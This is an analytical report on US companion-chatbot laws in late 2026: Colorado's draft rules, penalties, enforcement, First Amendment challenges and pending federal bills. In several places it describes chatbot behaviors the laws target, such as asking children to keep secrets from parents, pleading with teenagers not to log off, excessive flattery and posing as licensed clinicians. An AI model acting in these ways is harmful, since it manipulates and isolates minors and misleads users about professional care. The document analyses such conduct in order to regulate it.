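According to the Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page, the office had to write rules for the separate law on automated decisions and chose to cover chatbots too. It took informal comments until 13 July and filed the draft rules on 11 August.

Comments had to reach the Colorado Department of Law by 4 September to influence the next draft. The department received more than sixty by then, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for 26 October, and written comments closed that night. The department had promised a revised draft by 23 September but released it on 6 October, which left 20 days before the hearing instead of 33.

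By then the department had received hundreds of comments. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that most of the testimony concerned automated decisions, such as when a tool "materially influences" a loan or hiring decision. The rules on what a chatbot may say to a child got much less attention.

The department adopted the final rules on 19 November. Most of the changes that law firms have described since August concern automated decisions. The October version added a presumption about when a tool influences a decision, and the adopted version expressly covers loan servicing and debt collection, according to National Law Review. The law firms' summaries mention no change to the factors on technically feasible or reasonable measures, but this is weak evidence that the factors are unchanged, because the firms wrote for lenders and employers.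 The October draft renumbered some rules, so Rules 11.3 and 11.4 may now be 12.3 and 12.4.

In late November the rules still needed the attorney general's opinion, filing with the secretary of state and publication, according to Moore & Van Allen. They cannot become final until 20 days after publication, so the state has to publish them by 12 December to meet the draft's effective date of 1 January 2027.

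A delay wouldn't postpone the duties, which come from the statute and begin on 1 January. Providers would have to meet them without final guidance. xAI's lawsuit has restricted enforcement of the law on automated decisions, but it doesn't target the chatbot law.

### Too little time, or too little protection

The US Chamber of Commerce objected that companies would have almost no time between the publication of the final rules and the date they take effect. In October, Crenshaw asked on its behalf for at least twelve months after publication, a grace period, or a phased-in schedule.

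The department kept the January date. In a cover letter that Crenshaw quotes, it answered that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and use discretion while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw replied that such a statement doesn't define "egregious" or "intentional" and doesn't bind anyone later. The Chamber wanted the promise written into the rules, along with a chance for companies to fix a violation before the state acts.

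That criticism is strong. Attorney General Phil Weiser ran for governor in November, so a successor who never made the promise will take over the office in January. That successor would have no obligation to show restraint toward the company that retested its bot too lightly in March.

The request for a twelve-month delay makes less sense for Rules 11.3 and 11.4, which mainly explain how the department will judge duties that the statute already imposes. Postponing them would leave companies with the same duties and less information. The Chamber's argument fits rules that create new work better, such as the detailed annual report.

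The Chamber's other main complaint was that the rules go beyond the statutes. In September, *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026) argued this mostly with examples from automated decisions. On the protections for minors, the Chamber asked the department for more guidance on which factors make a measure reasonable or feasible and what evidence companies should keep, although the August draft already had two lists of such factors.

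The Chamber's better point was that the department should distinguish forbidden emotional dependence from role-play, companionship and emotional support, which the Chamber wanted the rules to allow. The six behaviors in Rule 11.4 only partly do this. They make clear that a bot shouldn't ask a child to keep secrets, but not whether it may tell a lonely 13-year-old "I'm always here for you", which is kind but could also encourage her to rely on the bot.

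In July, NetChoice asked for both flexible compliance standards and objective safety criteria, which are in tension. A rule requiring 1,000 tests after every update would be objective, but it would treat a minor bug fix like an entirely new model. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* shows that the department preferred flexibility. It wanted to clarify how it would judge providers' efforts while letting them innovate in how they comply.

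In July, EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked the department to use the rules to close loopholes in the legislation (EPIC, 2026). At the October hearing, EPIC's counsel Kara Williams warned that many of the draft rules would let "deployers" keep avoiding responsibility, according to EPIC. Deployers are companies that use automated decision tools, so her warning was about the other half of the rules.

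Parents had objected to both "technically feasible" and "reasonable" since the bill was before the legislature in the spring. Wilson reports that Weiser stood beside them on 13 October, a week after his department released the revised rules, as they called for a stronger law in 2027. The department can't give parents everything they want by rule because it has to work with the legislature's wording. It can make that wording harder to exploit, as the factors on industry practice and on not deploying do for sexual content. Rule 11.4 offers parents less because, although its tests are specific, a company that runs them, finds problems and fixes them fairly quickly has a good defense even if the bot has already told some children to keep secrets from their parents.

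### Could Colorado's rules guide other states?

Tobey and colleagues have good reasons for their forecast. Most of the twelve laws use "reasonable measures" for at least some duties, and a regulator with no guidance of its own will probably look at what another state has written. The factors also resemble what many companies already do to manage AI risks, as Tobey and colleagues point out. A company that sells one app nationwide is unlikely to retest it after updates for Colorado users alone.

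The timing also helps, because the laws of Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska begin to apply in July 2027, six months after Colorado's. Idaho's and Nebraska's bills shared a structure with Colorado's, so officials in those two states may find Colorado's reasoning easiest to adopt.

But other states apply the same words to different harms. California's SB 243 requires "reasonable measures" to prevent harmful content, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*, and *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026) describes the same standard for explicit content shown to minors. Washington's House bill also used it for sexual content. Colorado's rules put that harm under "technically feasible measures" instead. A California court hearing a case about an explicit image would therefore find the relevant harm in Colorado's Rule 11.3 but the "reasonable measures" standard in Rule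 11.4.

The court could still consider testing, retesting after updates, monitoring and repair, which are factors in both rules. It should be more careful with the factor on not deploying a service. Colorado lists that factor only under the standard under which cost may be irrelevant, and a California provider could fairly argue that its own legislature required less.

Colorado's Rule 11.4 is fairly close to Washington's law on emotional manipulation. Both cover secrecy, isolation from other people and displays of distress when a minor tries to leave. Washington also lists excessive praise and requests for gifts or purchases, which are not among Colorado's six behaviors. A provider that passed every test on Colorado's list could still fall short of Washington's law.

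Connecticut's law instead requires a provider's measures to "meet or exceed industry standards". Only Rule 11.3's factor on comparable safeguards is similar. Colorado's rules could still indirectly affect what Connecticut requires. If they lead most companies to retest their bots after each update, retesting becomes the industry standard, and a company in Connecticut that skips it fails to meet that standard. Colorado's rules could have less effect on what New York's law of October 2026 requires, because that law names specific things a bot may not tell a minor.

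The rules describe what Colorado's department will consider, but they don't require judges there to consider the same things, and courts in other states don't have to follow them. They would carry more weight after a few cases had shown how the department applies them, such as how many days count as "promptly". If the next attorney general pursues only egregious and intentional violations, the first cases will involve companies that barely tried to comply. Those cases would show little about how the department would treat a company that tested its bot, missed a fault and fixed it a week later.

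## Who can enforce the laws, and what does a violation cost?

Users can sue providers under the companion bot laws of California, Oregon and Washington, whether or not the attorney general acts. New York leaves enforcement of its 2025 law to the attorney general, and Colorado's legislature created no new right to sue.

The table gives the terms of these five laws. The entries for the West Coast states and New York come from Mondaq's comparison, except the California state penalty, which comes from a second Mondaq guide.

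| State | Can users sue? | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | Users: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. State: up to $2,500 per violation under consumer protection law |
| Colorado | No new right | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| New York | No | Up to $15,000 per day |
| Oregon | Yes | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Washington | Yes | Actual damages, which a court may increase up to threefold, subject to a $25,000 cap |

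Orrick lists both Washington and Oregon as states where users can claim statutory damages, a fixed sum that doesn't depend on proof of loss. Mondaq's account of Washington mentions no such sum, and IAPP describes Oregon as going further than Washington on this point.

For the other seven states, a provider should look up the penalty and any period for fixing a violation in each state's final act, because earlier versions of a bill are unreliable, as the history of Colorado's bill shows.

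### How Colorado's penalty grew from $1,000 to $20,000

The reported Colorado penalty of $1,000 per violation probably comes from the bill as introduced in February, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026). By 20 April the House had raised the penalty to $5,000 and made each unlawful output a separate violation (amended text, Colorado General Assembly, *House Bill 26-1263*, 2026).

The Senate seems to have removed both figures. The final fiscal note, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), covers the enacted law and mentions no penalty, and neither does the Colorado General Assembly's summary. The House's clause had replaced the general penalty in Colorado's Consumer Protection Act. Without that clause, the general penalty applies, because the Chatbot Safety Act is in Part 17 of the same act, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making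 Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026).

That penalty is up to $20,000 per violation, twenty times the $1,000 a provider might have budgeted. In Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026), the law's supporters gave the same figure on the day the governor signed it and said there was no cap on total liability.

A separate statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), sets the enforcement rules for Part 17. It requires the attorney general to send a notice before suing over a violation that looks fixable, and gives the company 60 days to fix it. But the clause covers only a "developer or deployer", which the statute defines in terms of automated decision tools. The chatbot law regulates "operators", so the 60 days probably don't apply to a companion app. Even a developer or deployer loses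 them if it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the clause expires in 2030.

It is also unclear whether Colorado's district attorneys can bring cases. The general penalty section lets them sue, and in May Colorado Legislative Council Staff expected them to receive some complaints about chatbots but assumed that the attorney general would handle most cases. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* describes the attorney general's authority under Senate Bill 26-189 as exclusive. The statute expressly reserves four sections to the attorney general, and the chatbot law isn't one of them, but a later clause refers to exclusive authority over all of Part 17. A provider sued by a district attorney could reasonably argue that only the attorney general can bring the case.

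### What counts as one violation?

Suppose a provider in Colorado knows that 10,000 of its users are minors and never shows them the required notice. This could count as one violation, for leaving the notice out of its design, or as 10,000, for failing to inform each user. At $1,000 per violation, the penalty would be either $1,000 or $10 million.

Colorado's general penalty section largely settles how violations are counted. In Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 6-1-112*, violating any provision counts as a separate violation "with respect to each consumer or transaction involved". A newer text published by Counsel Stack keeps that rule, subject to exceptions in two other subsections. The table shows how much the counting method affects the penalty.

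| Version of the Colorado law | Counting method | Maximum for 10,000 minors |
|---|---|---|
| Bill as introduced | One omission | $1,000 |
| Bill as introduced | Each minor | $10 million |
| House version | Each output, if every minor received 20 replies without a notice | $1 billion |
| General penalty | Each consumer | $200 million |

The House version's total is correct only if a reply without a notice is itself an unlawful output, which a provider would dispute. The $200 million is also a maximum, and a judge can set a much lower penalty. But it covers only one duty, and the maximum would double if the provider also failed to give the same minors privacy tools.

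The House version counted outputs. If the state counts by consumer under the general section, the penalty is higher than under the House version for a fault that reaches many users a few times each, and lower for one that harms a single user repeatedly. For example, if a bot sends one teenager 40 sexually explicit replies in a night, the House version would have allowed a penalty of $200,000, while the general section allows $20,000. If the bot instead sends one such reply to each of 40 teenagers, the House version would still have allowed $200,000, but the general section allows $800,000.

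The meaning of "transaction" is open to some dispute. If each conversation is a transaction, the teenager who chats every day for a month could account for 30 violations. A provider would answer that a free chat isn't a transaction because the user isn't buying anything. No court has had to decide this for the chatbot law, because a provider's duties don't begin until January.

New York's penalty doesn't depend on the number of users. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* confirms that it is up to $15,000 per day. A provider that showed no notices would risk $450,000 over 30 days and about $5.5 million over a year. A year's penalty could ruin a startup but would barely affect a company the size of OpenAI. A smaller uncertainty is whether a provider with neither notices nor a crisis protocol might owe $15,000 or $30,000 for each day.

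California's SB 243 doesn't define a violation. If a known minor chats for seven hours without seeing the two required break reminders, a court could count one violation or two. After 100 such days, damages for that one user could range from $1,000 to $200,000.

According to the second Mondaq guide, when the state itself sues under consumer protection law, violations may be counted per user or per day, depending on how the state brings the case. *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)*, a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, is some precedent for counting users. The California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the seller's false statements, however many each heard. But the court was interpreting the state's civil penalties, which are a different remedy from the damages SB 243 gives users.

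A dispute in Illinois shows how large the totals can get. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that the restaurant chain White Castle could have broken a biometric privacy law every time it scanned a worker's finger without proper consent, not only the first time. The company estimated that damages for its 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion. The next year the legislature limited each worker to one recovery. The court's ruling doesn't bind courts in California or Oregon, but a plaintiff's lawyer there could similarly argue that each missed reminder is a separate violation.

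### Should users be able to sue?

Supporters of private lawsuits doubt that attorneys general can enforce the laws alone. Jai Jaisimha, a cofounder of the Transparency Coalition, told Transformer that leaving enforcement to the attorney general is a problem in states where the office lacks staff, and that attorneys general often have to ask legislators for money.

Colorado's budget supports this view. Senate Bill 26-189, which regulates automated decisions, set aside $46,190 for the Department of Law on the assumption that the work would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. The chatbot law came with no new money or staff. Its May fiscal note was based on the assumption that providers would obey the law and that the department would handle any chatbot investigations as part of its existing work on consumer complaints.

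Penalties from one case wouldn't necessarily pay for the next. Colorado's go to the state's general fund, and New York's help pay for suicide prevention. Both uses are sensible, but they leave each state's attorney general dependent on the legislature for enforcement money.

Business groups have historically argued that a private right of action leads to excessive or frivolous lawsuits, according to Transformer. The objection is strongest where the law sets a minimum award. A missed reminder might not harm a user at all, but at $1,000 each, 10,000 such users could bring a $10 million class action. California reduces this risk by allowing only people who suffered an actual injury to sue.

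Washington's law carries less of that risk, but families may also recover less under it. IAPP compares its private right of action to the one in the state's earlier health data law, and both work through Washington's Consumer Protection Act. That act covers injuries to "business or property", and the state's courts have held that it doesn't compensate for personal injury. A user could try to recover subscription fees, but parents whose child died would need another legal basis for most of their claim.

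A family can usually sue over a death under ordinary product liability or negligence law, and Senate Bill 26-189 preserves such claims in Colorado. The new private rights to sue therefore matter most for failures that do a little harm to many people, such as missing notices. An attorney general with few staff may well ignore those failures, but they are also the most likely to produce the lawsuits companies fear.

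All three West Coast states allow private suits under their companion bot laws. New York does not, and Colorado's law rules out any "new private right of action" but leaves room for dispute. Colorado's Consumer Protection Act already lets some injured consumers sue over deceptive trade practices. Senate Bill 26-189 makes a violation of Part 17 a deceptive trade practice and preserves existing rights, so a user might argue that the existing right to sue covers these violations. A provider would reply that allowing such a suit would create the new right that the statute rules out.

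Early drafts in Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska also favored companies by limiting users' lawsuits. The most restrictive of the bills that Transformer examined in March allowed only the attorney general to enforce the law.

### Enforcement so far

In New York's first public step, Governor Kathy Hochul wrote to companion bot companies in November 2025 to notify them that the state's law had taken effect. She didn't accuse any of them of a violation in the letter.

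The best-known lawsuits over companion bots rely on older legal claims, such as negligence and product liability. Megan Garcia, Juliana Peralta's family and Adam Raine's parents all sued before the first of the twelve laws took effect on 5 November 2025. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. Those settlements show that a company can face serious costs without a companion bot statute, but not how a court would apply one.

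Attorneys general have also used older laws, including against bots that posed as clinicians. Kentucky, which isn't one of the twelve states, sued Character.AI in January 2026 under the state's data privacy and unfair practices laws, as Bloomberg Government noted. But it is easier to prove that a provider failed to show a required notice than that its whole product was unfair.

Enforcement of the three laws now in force is harder to trace. Attorneys general often investigate confidentially and may settle before they file a complaint. In California, a user can add an SB 243 claim to a longer complaint about negligence or a defective product. If the whole case settles, the court won't rule on the SB 243 claim. Hawaii's law has applied only since July, so an investigation has had little time to become a public case.

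### What providers have changed

Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors on 29 October 2025, about two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 243. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Given the timing, the new law may have added to the pressure, but SB 243 doesn't require a provider to exclude minors, and the company was already facing several lawsuits.

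OpenAI's parental controls are even harder to attribute to the statutes. The company announced them in early September 2025, a week after the Raine family sued and more than a month before SB 243 became law. Lawsuits seem to have influenced both companies at least as much as the statutes did. Ash's withdrawal from Illinois was a clearer response to a state law, but that law was a ban on AI therapy, not a companion bot law.

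Other changes will be less visible to users. Mondaq advises companies with ordinary business chatbots to consider safeguards that stop users from forming an ongoing relationship with the bot, which could keep the product outside Washington's definition of a companion bot. It also advises providers of companion bots to start building systems that count crisis referrals. This is lawyers' advice and doesn't show how many companies have followed it.

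Contracts with chatbot suppliers may also change. Orrick warns that a company that licenses a chatbot may not know everything it can do. It recommends that companies check whether their insurance covers chatbot claims and who must pay under their contracts if the bot breaks the law. Otherwise, a shop whose licensed chatbot flirts with customers could owe damages for behavior it didn't ask for and can't fix without the supplier's help.

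## Can the laws survive the First Amendment and federal preemption?

Nobody appears to have challenged any of the twelve laws in court as of early December 2026. Technology companies have sued over social media laws instead. NetChoice (2026) sued Nebraska in May over its social media rules but did not challenge the chatbot provisions of LB 525. In November, Google, Meta and TikTok sued California over limits on autoplay and recommended content for children under 16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026).

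Lawsuits against the companion bot laws may still come, because NetChoice often sues shortly before a law takes effect. It sued New York on 13 November over a social media law that takes effect on 1 January, the same day as five of the companion bot laws.

Companies that won exemptions may also have little reason to sue. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that some of the enacted laws exempt most of the popular chatbots.

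### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment limits a state's power to restrict speech, so whether the laws survive depends largely on whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. Character.AI argued that they do when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and declined to decide whether the replies are speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. She let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, and she allowed the product liability claims only where they concerned defects in the app, not ideas expressed in it.

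The January 2026 settlement ended Garcia's case before an appeals court could rule. NPR has counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots, so another judge will probably have to answer the question.

Matthew Bergman, founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, told Bloomberg Government that chatbot output isn't speech because it isn't meant to communicate a person's thoughts. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that without First Amendment protection, governments could restrict chatbots based on viewpoint. For example, a state could forbid them to criticize its governor.

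Bergman's side can cite rulings on social media. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said the First Amendment can protect a platform's editorial choices, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether the protection would apply if a company left those choices to AI. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for five of the twelve states, later held that NetChoice had failed to show algorithmic feeds are protected expression, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*.

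But a feed sorts other people's posts, while a chatbot writes sentences that people read for their meaning. Users may have a right to read those sentences regardless of who or what wrote them. The states would be unwise to rely on a ruling that no chatbot output is speech.

### Notices that the bot is AI

A required notice is compelled speech, because the state makes a company say something it might not otherwise say. Courts review some of these requirements leniently. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court held that Ohio could make a lawyer who advertised "no fee unless you win" disclose that losing clients might still owe court costs.

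The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that a state can require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its goods or services if the requirement is reasonably related to a sufficient government interest and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. A notice that a companion bot is AI fits the "factual and uncontroversial" description well, since it is true and nobody disputes it.

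The best precedent for challengers comes from Colorado. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked a state law that required social media platforms to show minors warnings about the effects of using them. Colorado has appealed. In a complaint against a similar Minnesota law, NetChoice (2026) argues that such warnings force platforms to deliver the state's preferred message. The precedent may apply less well to notices that a companion bot such as Replika is not a person, because that fact is undisputed, while scientists still disagree about how social media affects teenagers.

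Challengers have a better argument against repeated warnings. NetChoice objects that New York's social media warnings "repeatedly interrupt users and block access to protected speech", according to Reuters' *New York sued over law requiring social media ‘warning label’*. Hourly reminders to minors in Connecticut and Washington also interrupt users, but a one-line message that lets the conversation continue is much less of a burden than a screen they can't skip.

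Colorado's August draft rules were more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because they required a label at least as large as the largest other text on the screen. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected California's notice requirement for pregnancy centers partly because the notice could drown out a center's own message. A billboard with two words on it would have had to include a 29-word state notice in as many as 13 languages. A short AI label is far less intrusive, but the font-size rule would be hard to defend if the label crowded out the chat.

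California's required warning that companion bots may not suit some minors is closer to an opinion, so a company could argue that it isn't "purely factual".

### Limits on what a bot may tell minors

The duties toward minors are the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because many of them depend on the content of what the bot says. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a state to prove that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The Court also rejected the argument that games deserve less protection because they are interactive.

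*California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, from the free speech group FIRE, builds on that decision to criticize SB 1119, "Adam's Law", which California enacted after SB 243. From July 2027, providers must take reasonable measures to keep a bot from giving a minor "excessive praise or flattery" or claiming a "special or unique understanding" of the minor. Default settings that only a parent can change will turn off the bot's memory and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day.

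FIRE argues that companies can't tell how much praise is excessive, so they will suppress lawful speech to be safe. It also points out that nobody would accept such rules for books or films. The same objections apply to Washington's rule on excessive praise and Connecticut's on "any romantic" interaction. A novelist may write a love story for 15-year-olds, so after *Brown*, a state that stops a bot from improvising one has to explain why interactivity justifies the different treatment.

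The states' best argument is that they regulate how a product behaves, not which ideas it conveys. A bot that pleads with a teenager not to log off isn't contributing to a debate, and a ban on such pleas still lets the teenager discuss loneliness with it. The Ninth Circuit's ruling on feeds and the Florida judge's distinction between product defects and ideas help this argument. The Congressional Research Service notes that some limits on platform design may not restrict speech, in which case a state needs only a rational basis for them.

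Evidence would matter under strict scrutiny. In *Brown*, the Court dismissed studies that showed only a correlation between violent games and aggression, and most research on companion bots and wellbeing also shows only correlation. The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues show cause and effect, though only in adults. A state could therefore defend a ban on guilt-inducing farewells far more easily than a ban on romance.

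Two other kinds of rule are safer under the First Amendment. Colorado's ban on unpredictable rewards mostly concerns points rather than ideas. Rules that keep sexual material from minors are safer if they cover only what is obscene by the standards for minors, which states have been able to restrict since *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968). A rule that covers "suggestive dialogue", as the House version of Washington's bill did, goes beyond that category.

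### Age checks

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires sites to verify users' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

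Among the twelve laws, Georgia's duty most closely matches the one in *Paxton* because it is tied to sexually explicit features. Colorado's duty also covers someone who uses a chatbot only for chemistry homework, so *Paxton* supports it much less.

Lower courts have often blocked age-check laws for sites other than pornography sites. National Law Review's *Indiana Social Media Law Faces First Amendment Challenge* lists Arkansas, Louisiana, Ohio, Tennessee, Georgia and Texas as states where courts have blocked similar social media laws, some only while appeals continue. But the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age checks for social media during a NetChoice lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025).

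Colorado can argue that it requires an age estimate, not proof of identity, and that most adults will never have to do anything. That argument weakens if a method wrongly classifies thousands of adults as minors and they have to provide documents. SB 1119 lets a provider apply the restrictions for minors to everyone instead, but adults then get a chatbot that the state has made fit for children. FIRE objects that adults would face time limits and settings that only a parent could change.

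### Crisis protocols and professional claims

A requirement to refer users to 988 is easy to defend, since the number is factual and the state's interest in preventing suicide is about as strong as any. Limits on what a bot may write to adults are harder to defend. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), which involved a nurse who had urged strangers online to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's bans on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting it. A provider could cite that case against a rule on encouragement, though few companies would want to publicly defend a bot that encourages suicide.

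The ban on posing as a licensed professional looks safest. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims, such as a paid app falsely telling a user that it is a licensed psychologist. Colorado's rule against claiming to be "equivalent" to a professional is more open to challenge, because it has no exception for a company that can prove the claim. A character who plays a doctor in an obviously fictional story isn't misleading anyone either.

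| Duty | Test a court would probably apply | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| No false claim to a professional license | No protection for misleading commercial claims | Safest |
| Notice that the bot is AI | *Zauderer* | Strong; weaker for oversized labels |
| Crisis referral | *Zauderer* | Strong |
| Blocking sexual content for minors | Lenient if the material is obscene for minors | Strong for explicit content, weaker for "suggestive" talk |
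| Age estimates for every account | Intermediate or strict scrutiny | Uncertain |
| Limits on praise, romance and emotional claims to minors | Probably strict scrutiny | Most exposed |

Since these duties are largely separate, a court could block one and leave the others in force. New York's 2025 law is the least exposed of the twelve to legal challenge because it consists mainly of notices and a crisis protocol.

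### Does xAI v. Weiser affect Colorado's chatbot law?

Elon Musk's xAI is challenging Colorado's law on automated decisions, not its Chatbot Safety Act. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the automated-decision law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion to block it, according to Moore & Van Allen. xAI has until 17 December, 28 days from the adoption of the final rules, to file that motion.

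The order doesn't delay the chatbot duties that begin on 1 January. However, Colorado adopted the rules for both laws together, so a successful challenge to the rulemaking procedure could also remove the chatbot guidance, though not the duties. Senate Bill 26-189, the law xAI is challenging, also contains some of the provisions for enforcing the chatbot law. A provider might argue that the order blocks those provisions too, but the state would have a good answer, since xAI's complaint is about automated decisions.

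### The executive order and child safety

Federal law can displace state law, but a president can't do this alone. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

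The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a national AI law that would not preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. This restriction applies only to what the administration may propose to Congress. It does not limit which laws the task force may challenge or which states may lose money, though people sometimes describe it as an exemption for child safety laws. It also covers only children, so it offers little protection to the companion bot laws in New York and Rhode Island, which impose no special duties toward minors.

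The Justice Department's suit against Colorado concerned the state's 2024 AI Act, which the legislature has since replaced. In July the FTC asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat similar laws as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law. Neither the suit nor the policy statement was aimed at a companion bot law, and suing over protections for children would be awkward for an administration that has promised to leave those protections in place.

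In June the White House offered to support federal online safety laws for children if Congress would preempt state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026). The deal would have threatened the companion bot laws only if the final text covered them. The House then passed a children's safety package without the preemption clause.

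### What the bills in Congress would change

That package, the KIDS Act, passed the House 267 to 117 on 29 June, according to Pillsbury (2026). It includes the SAFE Bots Act. Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026) describes the March version, under which providers would have to tell children that a chatbot is AI and advise a break after three hours. Chatbots could not pose as licensed professionals. These duties largely match what the states already require.

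The KIDS Act's chatbot duties would apply if a provider "should have known" that a user was a minor, while SB 243 requires actual knowledge. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Act would set a federal minimum and expressly preserve state laws that give minors greater protection. NetChoice has predicted that the Act will face the same First Amendment challenges as similar state laws.

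The GUARD Act would restrict minors more than any of the twelve state laws does. Senator Josh Hawley's substitute text, the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), would ban minors from using AI companions. Providers would have to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults. Every public chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is AI. Civil penalties would reach $250,000 per violation, compared with $20,000 in Colorado.

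The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026). The bill has been on the Senate calendar since 11 May. The substitute preserves state laws that are "at least as protective" of chatbot users. It is unclear whether that phrase covers a state law that lets minors use companion bots with safeguards, but the two laws would not directly conflict, because a provider could obey both by excluding minors. The substitute contains no crisis protocol, so the state protocols would still matter to adults.

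A complete ban is also harder to defend under the First Amendment than most of the state duties. It would cut a 17-year-old off from lawful conversation as well as from manipulation. *Paxton* wouldn't justify the ban, because an AI companion doesn't have to produce anything sexual.

Two narrower bills cleared the Senate Commerce Committee on 5 August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). The CHATBOT Act would require parental controls and privacy protections for minors. The Youth AI Privacy Act would bar chatbots from keeping a minor's personal data for more than 30 days without a parent's consent. Most of the twelve laws have no such limit, but the default settings in Colorado's August draft were stricter.

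Senators introduced two more bills in the summer. The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would create a federal framework for children's safety and privacy on chatbots. The other, from Andy Kim and Jon Husted, would require parental safeguards and bar bots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

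The FRONTIER Act, the main preemption bill in the House, would barely affect companion bots. It covers developers of the largest models and would stop states from adding certain duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. It exempts protections for minors and rules for companies that deploy AI, and these exemptions should cover most duties of a companion bot provider. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill so that it would displace only weaker state laws.

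| Bill | Position in early December 2026 | Compared with the state duties |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | Passed the House | Mostly matches them; exceeds SB 243 on knowledge of age |
| GUARD Act | On the Senate calendar | Exceeds them for minors; has no crisis protocol |
| CHATBOT Act | Through committee | Broadly matches the rules on parental controls |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Through committee | Exceeds most of them on stored data |
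| SAFE KIDS Act | Introduced in June | Covers similar ground |
| Kim–Husted bill | Introduced in July | Broadly matches the rules for minors |
| FRONTIER Act | Under revision | Would replace few, if any |

Companies still have a reasonable case for one national standard. At a December panel, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, said that some laws require age verification while restricting the data needed to do it. Alan Butler of EPIC answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections and that courts could resolve direct conflicts between state and federal rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal minimum like the one in the KIDS Act would satisfy Butler more than Schruers, because providers would still have to follow every stricter state law.

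These bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and the annual defense bill is one of the few measures that might still carry other legislation. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that the Senate's version in mid-November included a proposal to let more victims of online child sexual exploitation sue platforms, but she mentions no chatbot bill in it. Democrats will control both chambers in January, when sponsors can reintroduce their bills.
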